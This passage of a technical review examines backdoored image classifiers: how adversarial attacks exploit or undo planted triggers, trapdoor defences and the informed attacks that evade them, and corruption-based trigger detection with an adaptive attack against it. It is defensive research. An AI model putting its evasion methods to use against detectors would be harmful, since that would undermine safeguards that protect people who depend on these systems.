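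| Trigger | CIFAR-10: distance to triggered picture | CIFAR-10: distance to benign network's adversarial example | Traffic signs: distance to triggered picture | Traffic signs: distance to benign network's adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Sinusoidal stripe | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Blended image | 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Input-dependent | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
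| WaNet warp | 0.90 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

The triggered picture is closer in all ten comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 it is at most about half as far away. The first version of this work, *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022), described the result as adversarial and triggered images activating the same subset of neurons. *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024) also reports similarities between the two kinds of image in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

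The measurement has a simple alternative explanation, though. The features come from the layer just before the final decision, where pictures that the network puts in the same class have to be somewhat similar. The network classifies the triggered pictures and a large share of the adversarial examples as birds, so their features would be close even if the attack had produced that label without using the backdoor. The adversarial examples made against the benign network are a poor baseline because they were aimed at a different model and at no particular class.

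Niu and colleagues don't report how far the adversarial examples are from ordinary pictures of birds. If they were closer to pictures of trucks with the trigger than to real birds, that would be good evidence that they use the backdoor. In the paper's two-dimensional plot of the features, most of the adversarial images, triggered images and ordinary target-class images lie together, as one would expect if all three simply shared a class. The paper presents its own mechanism, in which the adversarial attack tends to pick out and activate backdoor neurons, as speculation.

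### The backdoor direction

Examining earlier layers, before the network has determined a class, is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. Karayalçin and colleagues do this in their vision transformers. Besides the tokens for the image patches, these networks have a class token, which collects information from the other tokens layer by layer. The network computes its prediction from the class token after the final layer.

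For each layer $l$, they take pairs of pictures with and without the trigger and average the change in the network's internal activations:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{pair}}|} \sum_{(x,\,x_t) \in X_{\text{pair}}} \left(x_t^l - x^l\right).$$

In this formula, $x^l$ is the activations at layer $l$ for the clean image, $x_t^l$ is the activations for the same image with the trigger, and $r^l$ is the backdoor direction. Computing $r^l$ requires knowing the trigger, so it is useful for research but can't serve as a defence.

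An average difference could be a mere by-product of the trigger, so they checked whether the network actually uses it. The checks covered the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%. Adding the direction to all tokens of clean pictures sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Adding it to the class token alone sent 67.6%. They also removed the direction from the weights of every layer that writes into the network's running state,

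$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}W,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction from the most representative layer, scaled to length 1. This cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The blended trigger on CIFAR-100 was the one that survived. With that exception, a single direction seems to carry most of the backdoor.

The next step was to attack clean pictures with PGD and record how each attack shifted the class token, $v_i^l = a_i^l - x_i^l$, where $a_i$ is the attacked picture. The cosine similarity between $v_i^l$ and $r^l$ is 1 if the attack shifts the activations in the same direction as the trigger, 0 if the two shifts are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives mean similarities for models with 10% of their training data poisoned, with separate values for attacked pictures that the model assigned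 to the target class and for the rest.

| Dataset and trigger | Layer 8: reached target class | Layer 8: others | Layer 11: reached target class | Layer 11: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BPP | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSBA | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
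| Tiny-ImageNet, TrojanNN | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, BPP | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.23 | −0.16 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The layer 11 columns have the same problem as the feature distances. By that layer, the backdoor direction includes the shift toward the target class, so any image the model assigns to that class will show some similarity to that direction. Karayalçin and colleagues interpret the late rise in similarity for BadNets this way.

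The middle layers are more informative. In the CIFAR-100 models with WaNet and BPP triggers, the average similarity for pictures that reach the target class jumps between layers 5 and 6, from 0.08 to 0.68 with WaNet and from 0.22 to 0.80 with BPP. Pictures that end up in other classes show no such jump with WaNet and only a small one with BPP. In these two models, PGD reaches the target class largely by activating the planted response.

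The difference in similarity between pictures that reach the target and those that don't matters more than how far either value is from zero. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 model with a blended trigger and 1% poisoning, the similarity is 0.53 for the first group and 0.57 for the second. Because the similarity is high in both groups, it probably reflects how the early layers respond to any fine pattern laid over a picture.

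On CIFAR-10, the results weaken some of the evidence from the class counts. With SSBA, the pictures that reached class 0, the target, are no closer to the backdoor direction in layer 8 than the others, although the counts had suggested a mild pull toward that class. These pictures seem to have reached class 0 without using the backdoor, as one would expect if that class attracts errors in any network of this kind. The results are mixed for the WaNet model, which had a much higher count. The mean similarity for its target-class pictures is only 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so some of them must follow the trigger closely while many others don't follow it at all.

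SSBA on Tiny-ImageNet is a contrast, because the share of attacked pictures classified as the target jumped between 5% and 10% poisoning. The similarity in layer 6 rose with it, from 0.30 to 0.81. Whatever the cause of the jump, PGD can easily activate the backdoor from clean pictures in the model with 10% poisoning, but mostly not in the one with 5%.

The near-zero values for BadNets are hard to interpret because Karayalçin and colleagues measured only the class token. Their experiments indicate that information about a fixed patch reaches this token later than information about WaNet, BPP or SSBA triggers. Until then, it stays in the tokens for the patch's corner of the image. If PGD activated the patch detectors there, this might not show up in the class token at layer 8. The negative result for SSBA on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because information about that trigger reaches the class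 token by about layer 6.

### Which triggers fit in the pixel budget

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD can exploit nearly invisible triggers because its budget allows only nearly invisible changes. Suppose a trigger shifts each of $n$ colour values by $a$ steps out of 255, and the network detects it by adding up those shifts. The full trigger then produces a response proportional to $na$. A perturbation with a budget of $\varepsilon$ steps can produce at most $n\varepsilon$, or a fraction $\varepsilon/a$ of the trigger's response.

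With a budget of eight intensity steps per pixel value, an attack can reproduce one sixteenth of the shift caused by a patch that moves its pixels by 128 steps. A picture blended in at 10% shifts values by up to 25 steps, so the attack can reproduce about a third of the largest shifts. Colour quantization shifts values by at most about four steps before dithering, so the budget is about twice what the attack needs to reproduce the whole trigger.

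The number of pixels $n$ cancels out, so whether a trigger is within reach of an adversarial perturbation depends on how far it moves each value, not on how widely it is spread over the picture. Triggers that make small changes are usually also widespread, because a network can't learn to detect a trigger that hardly changes any pixel unless it changes a great many of them.

This explains why PGD can imitate BPP but not a BadNets patch. The explanation fits WaNet less well, because warping an image barely changes its smooth areas but can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than eight steps. The budget may therefore not cover the whole warp, though perhaps a partial imitation is enough.

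Low visibility isn't sufficient either. SSBA triggers are faint in every model, yet PGD exploited them heavily in only one. The gradient formula suggests that an attack follows whichever wrong class already has the most weight. On many pictures, another class may be easier to reach than the backdoor's target, so PGD may not use a trigger even when it fits within the budget. Planting one pattern at several strengths and attacking each model in the same way would test the budget explanation directly, but neither Niu and colleagues nor Karayalçin and colleagues did this.

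### Attacking pictures that already carry the trigger

The reverse experiment starts with an image of a truck containing the trigger, which the backdoored model labels "bird", and runs PGD to change that label. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each of six triggers, with 10% of the data poisoned. They attacked clean and triggered training images and counted the PGD steps until the predicted label changed.

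The triggered pictures took more steps with all six triggers, and the increase was larger for the input-dependent, Trojan and WaNet triggers than for the patch and the blended image. When the label changed, at least 40% of the triggered pictures returned to their true class, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over the nine other classes.

The difference in steps is reliable enough to help separate poisoned training pictures from clean ones. Yin and colleagues ranked training pictures by a score based on the step count and the size of the loss gradient. On average across five triggers, they caught 98.35% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones.

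Yin and colleagues think triggered pictures are slow to flip because the trigger is strongly linked to the target class. PGD moves each value by the same amount at every step, however flat the loss is, so the number of steps roughly measures how far a picture lies from the edge of its class. Triggered pictures evidently lie deep inside the target region. But clean pictures that a model classifies with great confidence should also be slow to flip, and Yin and colleagues compare triggered pictures with clean pictures in general. A comparison with equally confident clean pictures would show whether the trigger adds anything beyond confidence.

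They speculate that pictures return to their true class because the perturbed picture no longer activates the backdoor neurons, so the model judges the rest of the image. Karayalçin and colleagues looked for signs of this in their transformers, using 15 PGD steps on triggered test pictures. On CIFAR-100, they report that 20–50% of the pictures returned to their original class, and describe the tendency as somewhat weaker than in the earlier work. The raw percentages are lower, but an even spread over 100 classes would return only about 1%. On CIFAR-10, their counts work out to 60–71% for the patch, blended, WaNet and SSBA triggers, 31–54% for BPP and 13–30% for TrojanNN. Most of these are well above the 40% minimum that Yin and colleagues give.

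TrojanNN's results are odd on CIFAR-100 too. The summary percentages give a return rate of 35–48%, but the counts for the same models are only 5–11% of the 3,200 attacked pictures. The most likely explanation is that the percentages leave out pictures whose label never changed. If so, 70–90% of the TrojanNN pictures kept their label through all 15 steps, which would make TrojanNN by far the hardest of these triggers to undo.

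Inside the network, the attack moves activations against the backdoor direction. In the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, the mean similarity in layer 9 for pictures that returned to their original class was −0.92 with SSBA, −0.87 with the blended trigger, −0.80 with BPP, −0.74 with WaNet and −0.64 with the patch. It was nearly the same for pictures that changed to another class or kept the target label, ranging from −0.91 for SSBA to −0.54 for the patch. TrojanNN was again the exception, at −0.42 for the pictures that returned and zero for the rest, which fits the idea that most of the rest never changed label.

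Some of this reversal is bound to happen, since an image can't leave the target class without losing whatever put it there. The middle layers again give better evidence. With SSBA, the similarity falls from −0.47 in layer 5 to −0.79 in layer 6, about where the trigger's information reaches the class token. So PGD appears to cancel the trigger's signal soon after it reaches the class token, rather than only outweighing it at the end of the network. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the extra steps to this cancellation. They may well be right, but they compare the activations only before and after the whole attack, so they can't tell which steps cancelled the signal.

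PGD's budget is far too small to draw the patch on a clean image, and after an attack on a clean image the class token shows no sign of the patch in the middle layers. The same budget can't erase the patch from a triggered image, but the attack still reverses much of the patch's effect on the class token. One possible reason for this difference is that the patch detectors are inactive on clean images, which gives PGD little gradient to follow, but active on triggered images, where PGD can suppress them. PGD may instead leave the detectors alone and strengthen the evidence for "truck" until it overrides them. Measuring the tokens in the patch's corner would help decide between these explanations.

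## Triggers planted on purpose to catch adversarial attacks

If a planted trigger gives PGD a shortcut to the target class, a model's owner could plant one deliberately, record its effect on the network's activations, and treat any input that produces similar activations as an attack. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) built a defence on this idea in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* and called the planted trigger a trapdoor. A trapdoor is technically a backdoor, but one that the defender hopes attackers will trigger unknowingly.

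The defence also allows a test of the shortcut account that class counts can't provide. Shan and colleagues used only targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the class in advance, so their experiments measure how a perturbation reaches that class, and in particular whether it does so by imitating the trapdoor.

### How the defence works

Suppose the owner wants to catch pictures that someone has altered so that the model labels them "bird".

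1. The owner stamps a pattern of random noise, six pixels by six, on the bottom right corner of many training pictures and labels them "bird". This works as for a BadNets patch, except that the mask $m$ is 0.1 inside the square instead of 1. The trapdoor is therefore a faint overlay that shifts each colour value by at most about 25 steps out of 255.
2. Training runs as for any poisoned model, with an added weight that sets how much the trapdoored pictures count. In the finished models the trapdoor worked on more than 97% of test pictures.
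3. The owner computes the trapdoor's signature, $S = \mathbb{E}[g(T(x))]$. Here $T(x)$ is a picture with the trapdoor added, $g$ gives the activations just before the network turns its scores into probabilities, and the average runs over many pictures from other classes.
4. When the model is in use, a detector computes the cosine similarity between each input's activations and $S$, and flags the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold using ordinary pictures, so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of them, usually 5%.

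To protect every class, the owner plants a different trapdoor for each one. Each trapdoor consists of five small squares scattered over the picture. The detector then compares an input only with the signature of the class the model assigned to it.

### What the theorem assumes

Shan and colleagues claim to prove that trapdoors shape the search for adversarial examples. Their first theorem concerns a trapdoor that works with probability at least $1-\mu$ on any picture outside the target class. If an adversarial example $x_{\text{adv}}$ satisfies

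$$\cos\left(g(x_{\text{adv}}),\, g(T(x))\right) \ge \sigma$$

for some $\sigma$ close to 1, then it too reaches the target class with probability at least $1-\mu$. A second theorem allows the attacker's pictures to come from a different distribution than the owner's. If the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event differ by at most $\rho$, the guarantee becomes $1-(\mu+\rho)$. With a trapdoor that works 97% of the time and $\rho = 0.05$, that is 92%.

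The theorem assumes the resemblance to the trapdoor rather than proving it. It shows that an adversarial example would succeed if its activations matched those of a trapdoored picture, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from those activations. It doesn't show that PGD would find such an example. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this and use experiments to address the question.

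Their proof treats the gradient toward the trapdoor as the main gradient toward the target class, but this is based on the trapdoor's success rate, which doesn't guarantee such a gradient at a clean image. The linear theorem of Niu and colleagues does derive a slight resemblance to the trigger.

### Detection rates and their cost

Shan and colleagues ran six attacks on each of four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10 and faces from videos (YouTube Face). PGD took 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) and Elastic Net attacks look for as small a perturbation as possible. BPDA and SPSA get around defences that hide the gradient; BPDA approximates it, and SPSA tries small random changes.

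With one protected class, the detector caught 93.8% to 100% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack and dataset. The table gives the results with a trapdoor in every class. The detection rates are for a 5% false positive rate.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy without trapdoors | Clean accuracy with trapdoors | PGD examples caught | CW examples caught | Lowest rate of the six attacks |
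|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 100% | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 100% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

The trapdoors lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point at most, even when the network learned 1,283 of them. False alarms are a bigger problem. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a 5% false positive rate means about 50 false alarms for every attack caught. At a 2% false positive rate, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%.

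With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on models without trapdoors. Because success rates were already so high without trapdoors, it is hard to tell whether adding them makes a model easier to attack.

### Evidence that the trapdoor attracts the attack

A high detection rate alone doesn't show that the attacks used the trapdoor. MagNet, an earlier detector that plants nothing in the model, caught 93–95% of the same attacks on average, compared with 97–98% for trapdoors. The trapdoor detector's criterion is more informative than its detection rate, because the detector flags a picture only when the picture resembles the trapdoor's signature.

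Niu and colleagues' feature comparison left open whether adversarial and triggered pictures look similar to the model only because it puts them in the same class. The trapdoor detector partly answers this. When every class has a trapdoor, the detector also compares real birds with the bird trapdoor's signature, yet it flags only about 5% of ordinary pictures. Adversarial pictures classified as birds are therefore usually closer to the signature than real birds are. The detector also works with activations from earlier in the network, and on traffic signs it caught more than 96% of CW examples using any layer after the first two.

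Two more results fit the shortcut account. When Shan and colleagues added fewer than about three trapdoored traffic signs per 100 clean ones, the network failed to learn the trapdoor and detection failed too. When they made the CW attack search for examples that the model would misclassify with greater confidence, the trapdoor detection rate stayed at 97–100%, while the rate for LID, another earlier detector, fell below 2%. An attacker who wants an image classified as "bird" with high confidence has more reason to use the strongest evidence for "bird" that the network has learned.

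This attraction is much stronger than anything Karayalçin and colleagues found for BadNets patches in vision transformers, where the class token showed almost no sign of the patch in the middle layers. Several differences could explain this. The trapdoor is faint, so PGD can reproduce much more of it within its budget than it could of a solid patch. The attacks on trapdoored models targeted the trapdoor's own class, while those on the transformers were untargeted. The trapdoor training sets also contained many triggered pictures, though for the three smaller datasets the paper gives the ratio of trapdoored to clean pictures as 0.1 in one place and 0.5 in another. A malicious attacker has no reason to make a trigger this easy for PGD to find, so trapdoors probably show a stronger attraction than is usual for backdoors.

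Shan and colleagues also computed adversarial examples on benign models and tested them on the trapdoored versions, where at most 3% were classified as the intended class. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that planting the trapdoor had changed the model considerably. It may have done so, but targeted adversarial examples often transfer poorly between two benign networks as well, and the paper doesn't report that transfer rate for comparison. When the researchers trained a substitute model on a trapdoored model's outputs, the substitute did inherit the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples computed on it.

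### Attackers who know about the trap

All of these detection rates are for attackers who ignore the trapdoor. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested the basic version against an attacker who knows about the trapdoor and looks for pictures that the model misclassifies but that don't resemble the signature. The attacker easily found such pictures within the original budget of 8/255, and the detector caught none of them at a false positive rate of 10%.

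Carlini also reports the detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial picture a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Shan and colleagues had reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Against the informed attack the AUC was 0.02, so the adversarial pictures nearly always looked *less* like the trapdoor than ordinary pictures did. Keeping the signature secret doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker can estimate the signature from ordinary adversarial examples, which closely resemble it.

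This result undermines the defence but strengthens the case for attraction. Carlini's examples are misclassified but don't resemble the trapdoor, so a truck that the model takes for a bird doesn't have to look like a truck with the bird trapdoor, even though both pictures contain a truck. When ordinary attacks do produce that resemblance, the reason must be the path the optimizer takes.

Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini before publishing the final version of their paper in 2020, in which they report that his attacks break the basic defence. They proposed comparing only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can change at any time, and planting several trapdoors per class. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version and about 40% when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made little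 difference to this attacker's success rate. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary, and Carlini did not test the amended defence in his paper.

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), including Carlini, attacked the original team's trained CIFAR-10 model, with its random sampling of neurons, in two ways. Plain FGSM cut the model's accuracy to 6%, but the detector recognized the altered pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. An informed attack aimed each picture at a random wrong class. With the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, about 100% of these pictures reached the chosen class without being flagged. The original paper had reported a 2% success rate. Shan's team checked the new adversarial examples and confirmed that they evaded the detector.

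So a network can have a trigger that attracts an ordinary optimizer and still have many adversarial examples unrelated to that trigger. Planting the trapdoor changed which examples a simple attack found first but didn't remove the others.

The model's other adversarial examples aren't far away, either. Shan and colleagues had described trapdoors as smaller than the model's natural weaknesses, but the informed attack worked just as well with a budget of 0.01 per colour value, about two and a half steps out of 255. That is a tenth of the most that a trapdoor shifts any colour value. The comparison somewhat favours the attack, because the attack can change all 3,072 values in a picture while the trapdoor changes 135. Still, the trapdoor probably attracts PGD because the loss falls steeply in its direction rather than because it is the nearest way into the class. If that also holds for malicious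 backdoors, counting how many attacks reach the target class measures what one optimizer tends to find, and gives little evidence of where the rest of the model's adversarial examples are.

*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues) presents a different way to evade trapdoors. The attack makes adversarial examples whose activations are hard to tell from those of ordinary pictures in the target class. An adversarial "bird" then produces activations like a real bird's, without the trace of the trapdoor that the detector checks for.

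A general result also casts doubt on whether any detector could do what trapdoors at first seemed to do. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ could be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$. Given a picture that someone may have altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$, the classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for a picture that the detector accepts. The search can succeed because the unaltered original is one of the candidates. Any picture it finds has been accepted by the detector and lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so its label must be right.

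The search is far too slow to be practical, but in principle it could turn a trapdoor detector that caught every adversarial example within 8/255 into a highly robust classifier at 4/255. There is no reason to expect that much robustness from planting a few extra triggers. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers.

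### Later uses of trapdoors

Some publications still repeat the original claims despite these tests. For example, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes trapdoors as detecting state-of-the-art attacks accurately with minimal effect on normal classification. That description is right only for attackers who don't plan around the trapdoor.

*Trap-MID* (2024) applies the idea to model inversion attacks, which try to recover private training data, such as a person's face, by searching for an input that the model assigns to that person with high probability. This search also optimizes over inputs, so a planted shortcut might mislead it in the same way.

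DARCY is a trapdoor defence for text classifiers. It targets universal adversarial triggers, which are short strings of words that cause errors when added to many different texts. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes DARCY's detection of ordinary attacks as outstanding and reports that it improves with more trapdoors. The paper also presents an attack that searches for word strings whose features resemble those of ordinary texts in the target class. The classifier still assigns the altered texts to that class, but they don't activate the trapdoors.

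## Backdoored models under natural corruptions and distribution shift

PGD can produce a planted trigger because it follows the model's gradient, which may point toward the trigger. The gradient doesn't guide fog, camera noise or file compression, so a corruption that looks nothing like the trigger should rarely activate the backdoor.

Poisoning may also make a model worse at recognizing corrupted images, and corruption may weaken the trigger in images that carry it. Most of the evidence on both questions dates from 2020 to 2024.

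### Clean images

Few studies seem to compare backdoored and benign models directly on trigger-free pictures with corruptions such as fog or noise. Researchers usually compare the two on ordinary test pictures. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers in image classification, reports that poisoning nearly always lowers average accuracy on ordinary pictures, but by less than one percentage point. This result is only weak evidence of how the models perform on corrupted ones.

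The loss can be larger when the triggers are real objects. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, trained three face-recognition networks on photographs of ten volunteers. They poisoned a quarter of the training photographs, using wearable triggers such as sunglasses or a bandana. The benign networks had 99–100% clean accuracy. The backdoored VGG16 network lost at most two points with six of the seven triggers, but ResNet-50 fell to 90% with dot stickers and with both temporary tattoos. DenseNet fell to 90–94% with five of the triggers, and to 63% with earrings. The dataset had only 535 clean photographs, so these losses may not carry over to larger collections. Wenger and colleagues also blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them, but they describe the drop in accuracy only for the backdoored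 networks.

A sound comparison would need the same controls as a test of robust accuracy, plus a few specific to corruptions. Both models should get the same data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), because training on noisy or blurred pictures makes a model better at classifying them. For example, WaNet's extra training on correctly labeled warps might by itself raise accuracy under elastic distortion.

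Several seeds are necessary because chance differences can be as large as the effect. In *SoK*, one network's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet varied by about 0.6 points either way, and a backdoor typically lowered accuracy by less than one point. The comparison should also report accuracy for each corruption separately. If a backdoor lowered accuracy by 15 points under fog and not at all under the other 14 corruptions, average accuracy would fall by just one point, and chance could easily account for that.

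### Accidental activation

An ordinary picture can activate a backdoor if it contains something similar enough to the trigger. A black-and-white checkerboard in one corner is rare in photographs, but other triggers are much closer to everyday conditions. Yunfei Liu and co-authors proposed a trigger in 2020 that imitates a reflection in glass, and the WaNet and BPP triggers also look like ordinary image damage. Rain, blur or a colour shift might activate a backdoor with a trigger of this kind.

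To measure this, an experimenter would corrupt clean pictures without adding the trigger, count how many the backdoored model assigns to the target class, and subtract the count for a benign model. Published rates for weather-like triggers are hard to find, and the clearest measurements concern objects that people wear.

Dao, Le et al. (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, planted backdoors in a face-recognition network. Each backdoor should respond to only one person, and when that person wears the trigger, the network should identify them as a chosen colleague. The attacker adds faint perturbations to training photographs of the colleague, optimized to teach the network to associate the trigger with the colleague. He never puts a photograph of the trigger in the training set.

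The researchers tested two kinds of accident. In one, the intended person wore an object that resembled the trigger, and in the other, other people wore the trigger. They also tried a modified attack whose objective had extra "repel" terms to push the network to identify other people correctly when they wear the trigger.

| Trigger | Attack | ASR | Intended person with a look-alike object | Other people with the trigger |
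|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | Original | 98.7% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| Fake beard | With repel terms | 98.7% | 49.7% | 3.9% |
| Sunglasses | Original | 97.5% | 0.7% | 13.9% |
| Sunglasses | With repel terms | 97.5% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The look-alike rates differ by a factor of about 70 between two backdoors that work almost equally well, so we can't judge how specific a backdoor is from a high ASR. Each trigger had only one pair of people, so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the object or the pair. The repel terms hardly changed the response to look-alikes. Dao and colleagues point out that an attacker can't anticipate every similar object.

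These rates may be higher than for ordinary poisoning, because the network learned the trigger only indirectly, from perturbations that roughly reproduce its shape. They also need to be compared with a benign baseline, because a network can make such errors without a backdoor. For another pair of people, a network trained without poisoned pictures identified 26% of one person's sunglasses photographs as the other person, possibly because that person wears similar eyeglasses.

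Accidental activation is a problem for the attacker too. If a backdoor responds to anyone in sunglasses, an employee wearing them may set it off and report the fault. Dao and colleagues therefore limited the attack to one person.

### Testing whether corruptions affect a picture evenly

A corruption can weaken the trigger in a picture, the rest of the picture, or both. PGD often returns pictures with the trigger to their true class, but it searches for a change that does this, whereas a corruption damages the picture indiscriminately.

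Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, measured the result with the standard 15 corruptions at five severities. For each corruption $k$ and severity $n$ they computed two quantities:

$$A_{k,n} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \mathbb{1}\left[f(D_{k,n}(x_i)) = y_i\right], \qquad B_{k,n} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{1}\left[f(D_{k,n}(T(x_j))) = t\right].$$

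$D_{k,n}$ applies the corruption, $T$ adds the trigger, $t$ is the target class, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $A$ is the accuracy on corrupted images without the trigger, and $B$ is the ASR when the corruption comes after the trigger.

One study plotted accuracy on trigger-free images and attack success rate (ASR) for models with five kinds of backdoor. Accuracy fell at a similar rate under most corruptions, but ASR fell at different rates. Some corruptions disabled the trigger at low severity, while others left it working even when severe.

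A defender with a single suspicious picture can't compute either quantity, since he doesn't know the true label or the target class. The detection method of Liu and colleagues, called TeCo, therefore looks for changes in the model's answer:

1. Record the label that the model gives to the picture as it arrived.
2. For each of the 15 corruptions, raise the severity from 1 to 5 and write down the level at which the label first changes. If it never changes, write down 6.
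3. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and flag the picture if it exceeds a threshold.

The method needs nothing from the model except its labels, but it can take up to 75 extra queries per picture.

Hypothetical severities for two corruptions, blur and JPEG compression, show how the score works. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them.

| Picture | Label before corruption | Blur changes the label at | JPEG changes the label at | Score |
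|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, no trigger | Truck | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Truck with a corner patch | Bird | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Truck with a warp | Bird | Never (6) | 2 | 2.0 |

Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so even mild blur could turn a three-by-three checkerboard grey. JPEG compression discards fine detail but might preserve such a strong black-and-white contrast until the compression is fairly heavy. The warp, by contrast, could survive blur better than compression, because blur softens the picture's edges but leaves them in their shifted positions, while compression disturbs the fine detail around them, where a small shift is most visible. With a threshold of 1, TeCo would flag both triggered pictures and pass the clean one.

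The score measures unevenness across corruptions, so a trigger that fails at the first level of every corruption would score zero, as would one that survives them all. TeCo therefore depends on triggers surviving some corruptions better than others.

### How well TeCo detects triggers

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo with seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures, and its average AUC was 0.943. They compared it with STRIP, which blends the input image with clean ones and treats an unusually stable prediction as a sign of a trigger, and with FreqDetector, a classifier trained to spot traces of triggers in an image's frequencies. The table shows the AUC for PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

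| Trigger | STRIP | FreqDetector | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.790 | 0.989 | 0.911 |
| Blended image | 0.726 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| Input-dependent | 0.283 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| WaNet warp | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
| SSBA | 0.364 | 0.896 | 0.868 |

FreqDetector does better on four of these five triggers but is close to chance on the warping trigger. TeCo, by contrast, rarely fails badly. Its lowest AUC in the main comparison was 0.682, for the patch trigger in a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

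TeCo's detection performance depends mostly on noise. Liu and colleagues divided the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, and tested different combinations. Using all 15 corruptions gave an average AUC of 0.945. Leaving out noise lowered this to 0.771, while leaving out any other group lowered it only to between 0.923 and 0.938. Noise alone gave 0.780, and noise with any one other group gave at least 0.900. Blur and digital effects, the pair in the example above, are easy to explain but not especially good for detection, with an AUC of 0.734. The results are mainly evidence that triggers respond differently to noise than to other corruptions, which is a narrower finding than a general difference between all corruptions.

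TeCo computes its score without clean pictures, but a defender who has none must guess the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 1, TeCo correctly classified about 79% of pictures as clean or triggered when roughly half carried a trigger. Using 50 clean pictures to set the threshold raised this to around 90%.

TeCo was weaker against all-to-all backdoors, which have no single target class. Its average AUC against them on traffic signs was 0.775, compared with 0.940 for single-target backdoors in the same network.

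Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to evade their own test. They added a term to the training loss that penalizes the model when corruption affects a triggered picture differently from the same picture without the trigger. For the patch, this lowered the AUC from 0.911 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the ASR also fell, from 95% to 74% in the best case, where clean accuracy was only 51%.

They conclude that the unevenness is hard to avoid, but their SSBA results on CIFAR-10 are less reassuring. With a small weight on the new term, the AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the ASR only dropped from 97% to 92% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. An attacker might well accept those losses. The same attack didn't work on traffic signs or CIFAR-100, where the AUC stayed at about 0.91.

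Liu and colleagues think corruptions affect triggers unevenly because training makes the model rely on a simple pattern, which some corruptions destroy and others barely change. A clean image contains many kinds of detail, so no single corruption should affect it much more than the rest. If that were the whole explanation, clean images should be just as consistent across corruptions in a benign model as in a backdoored one.

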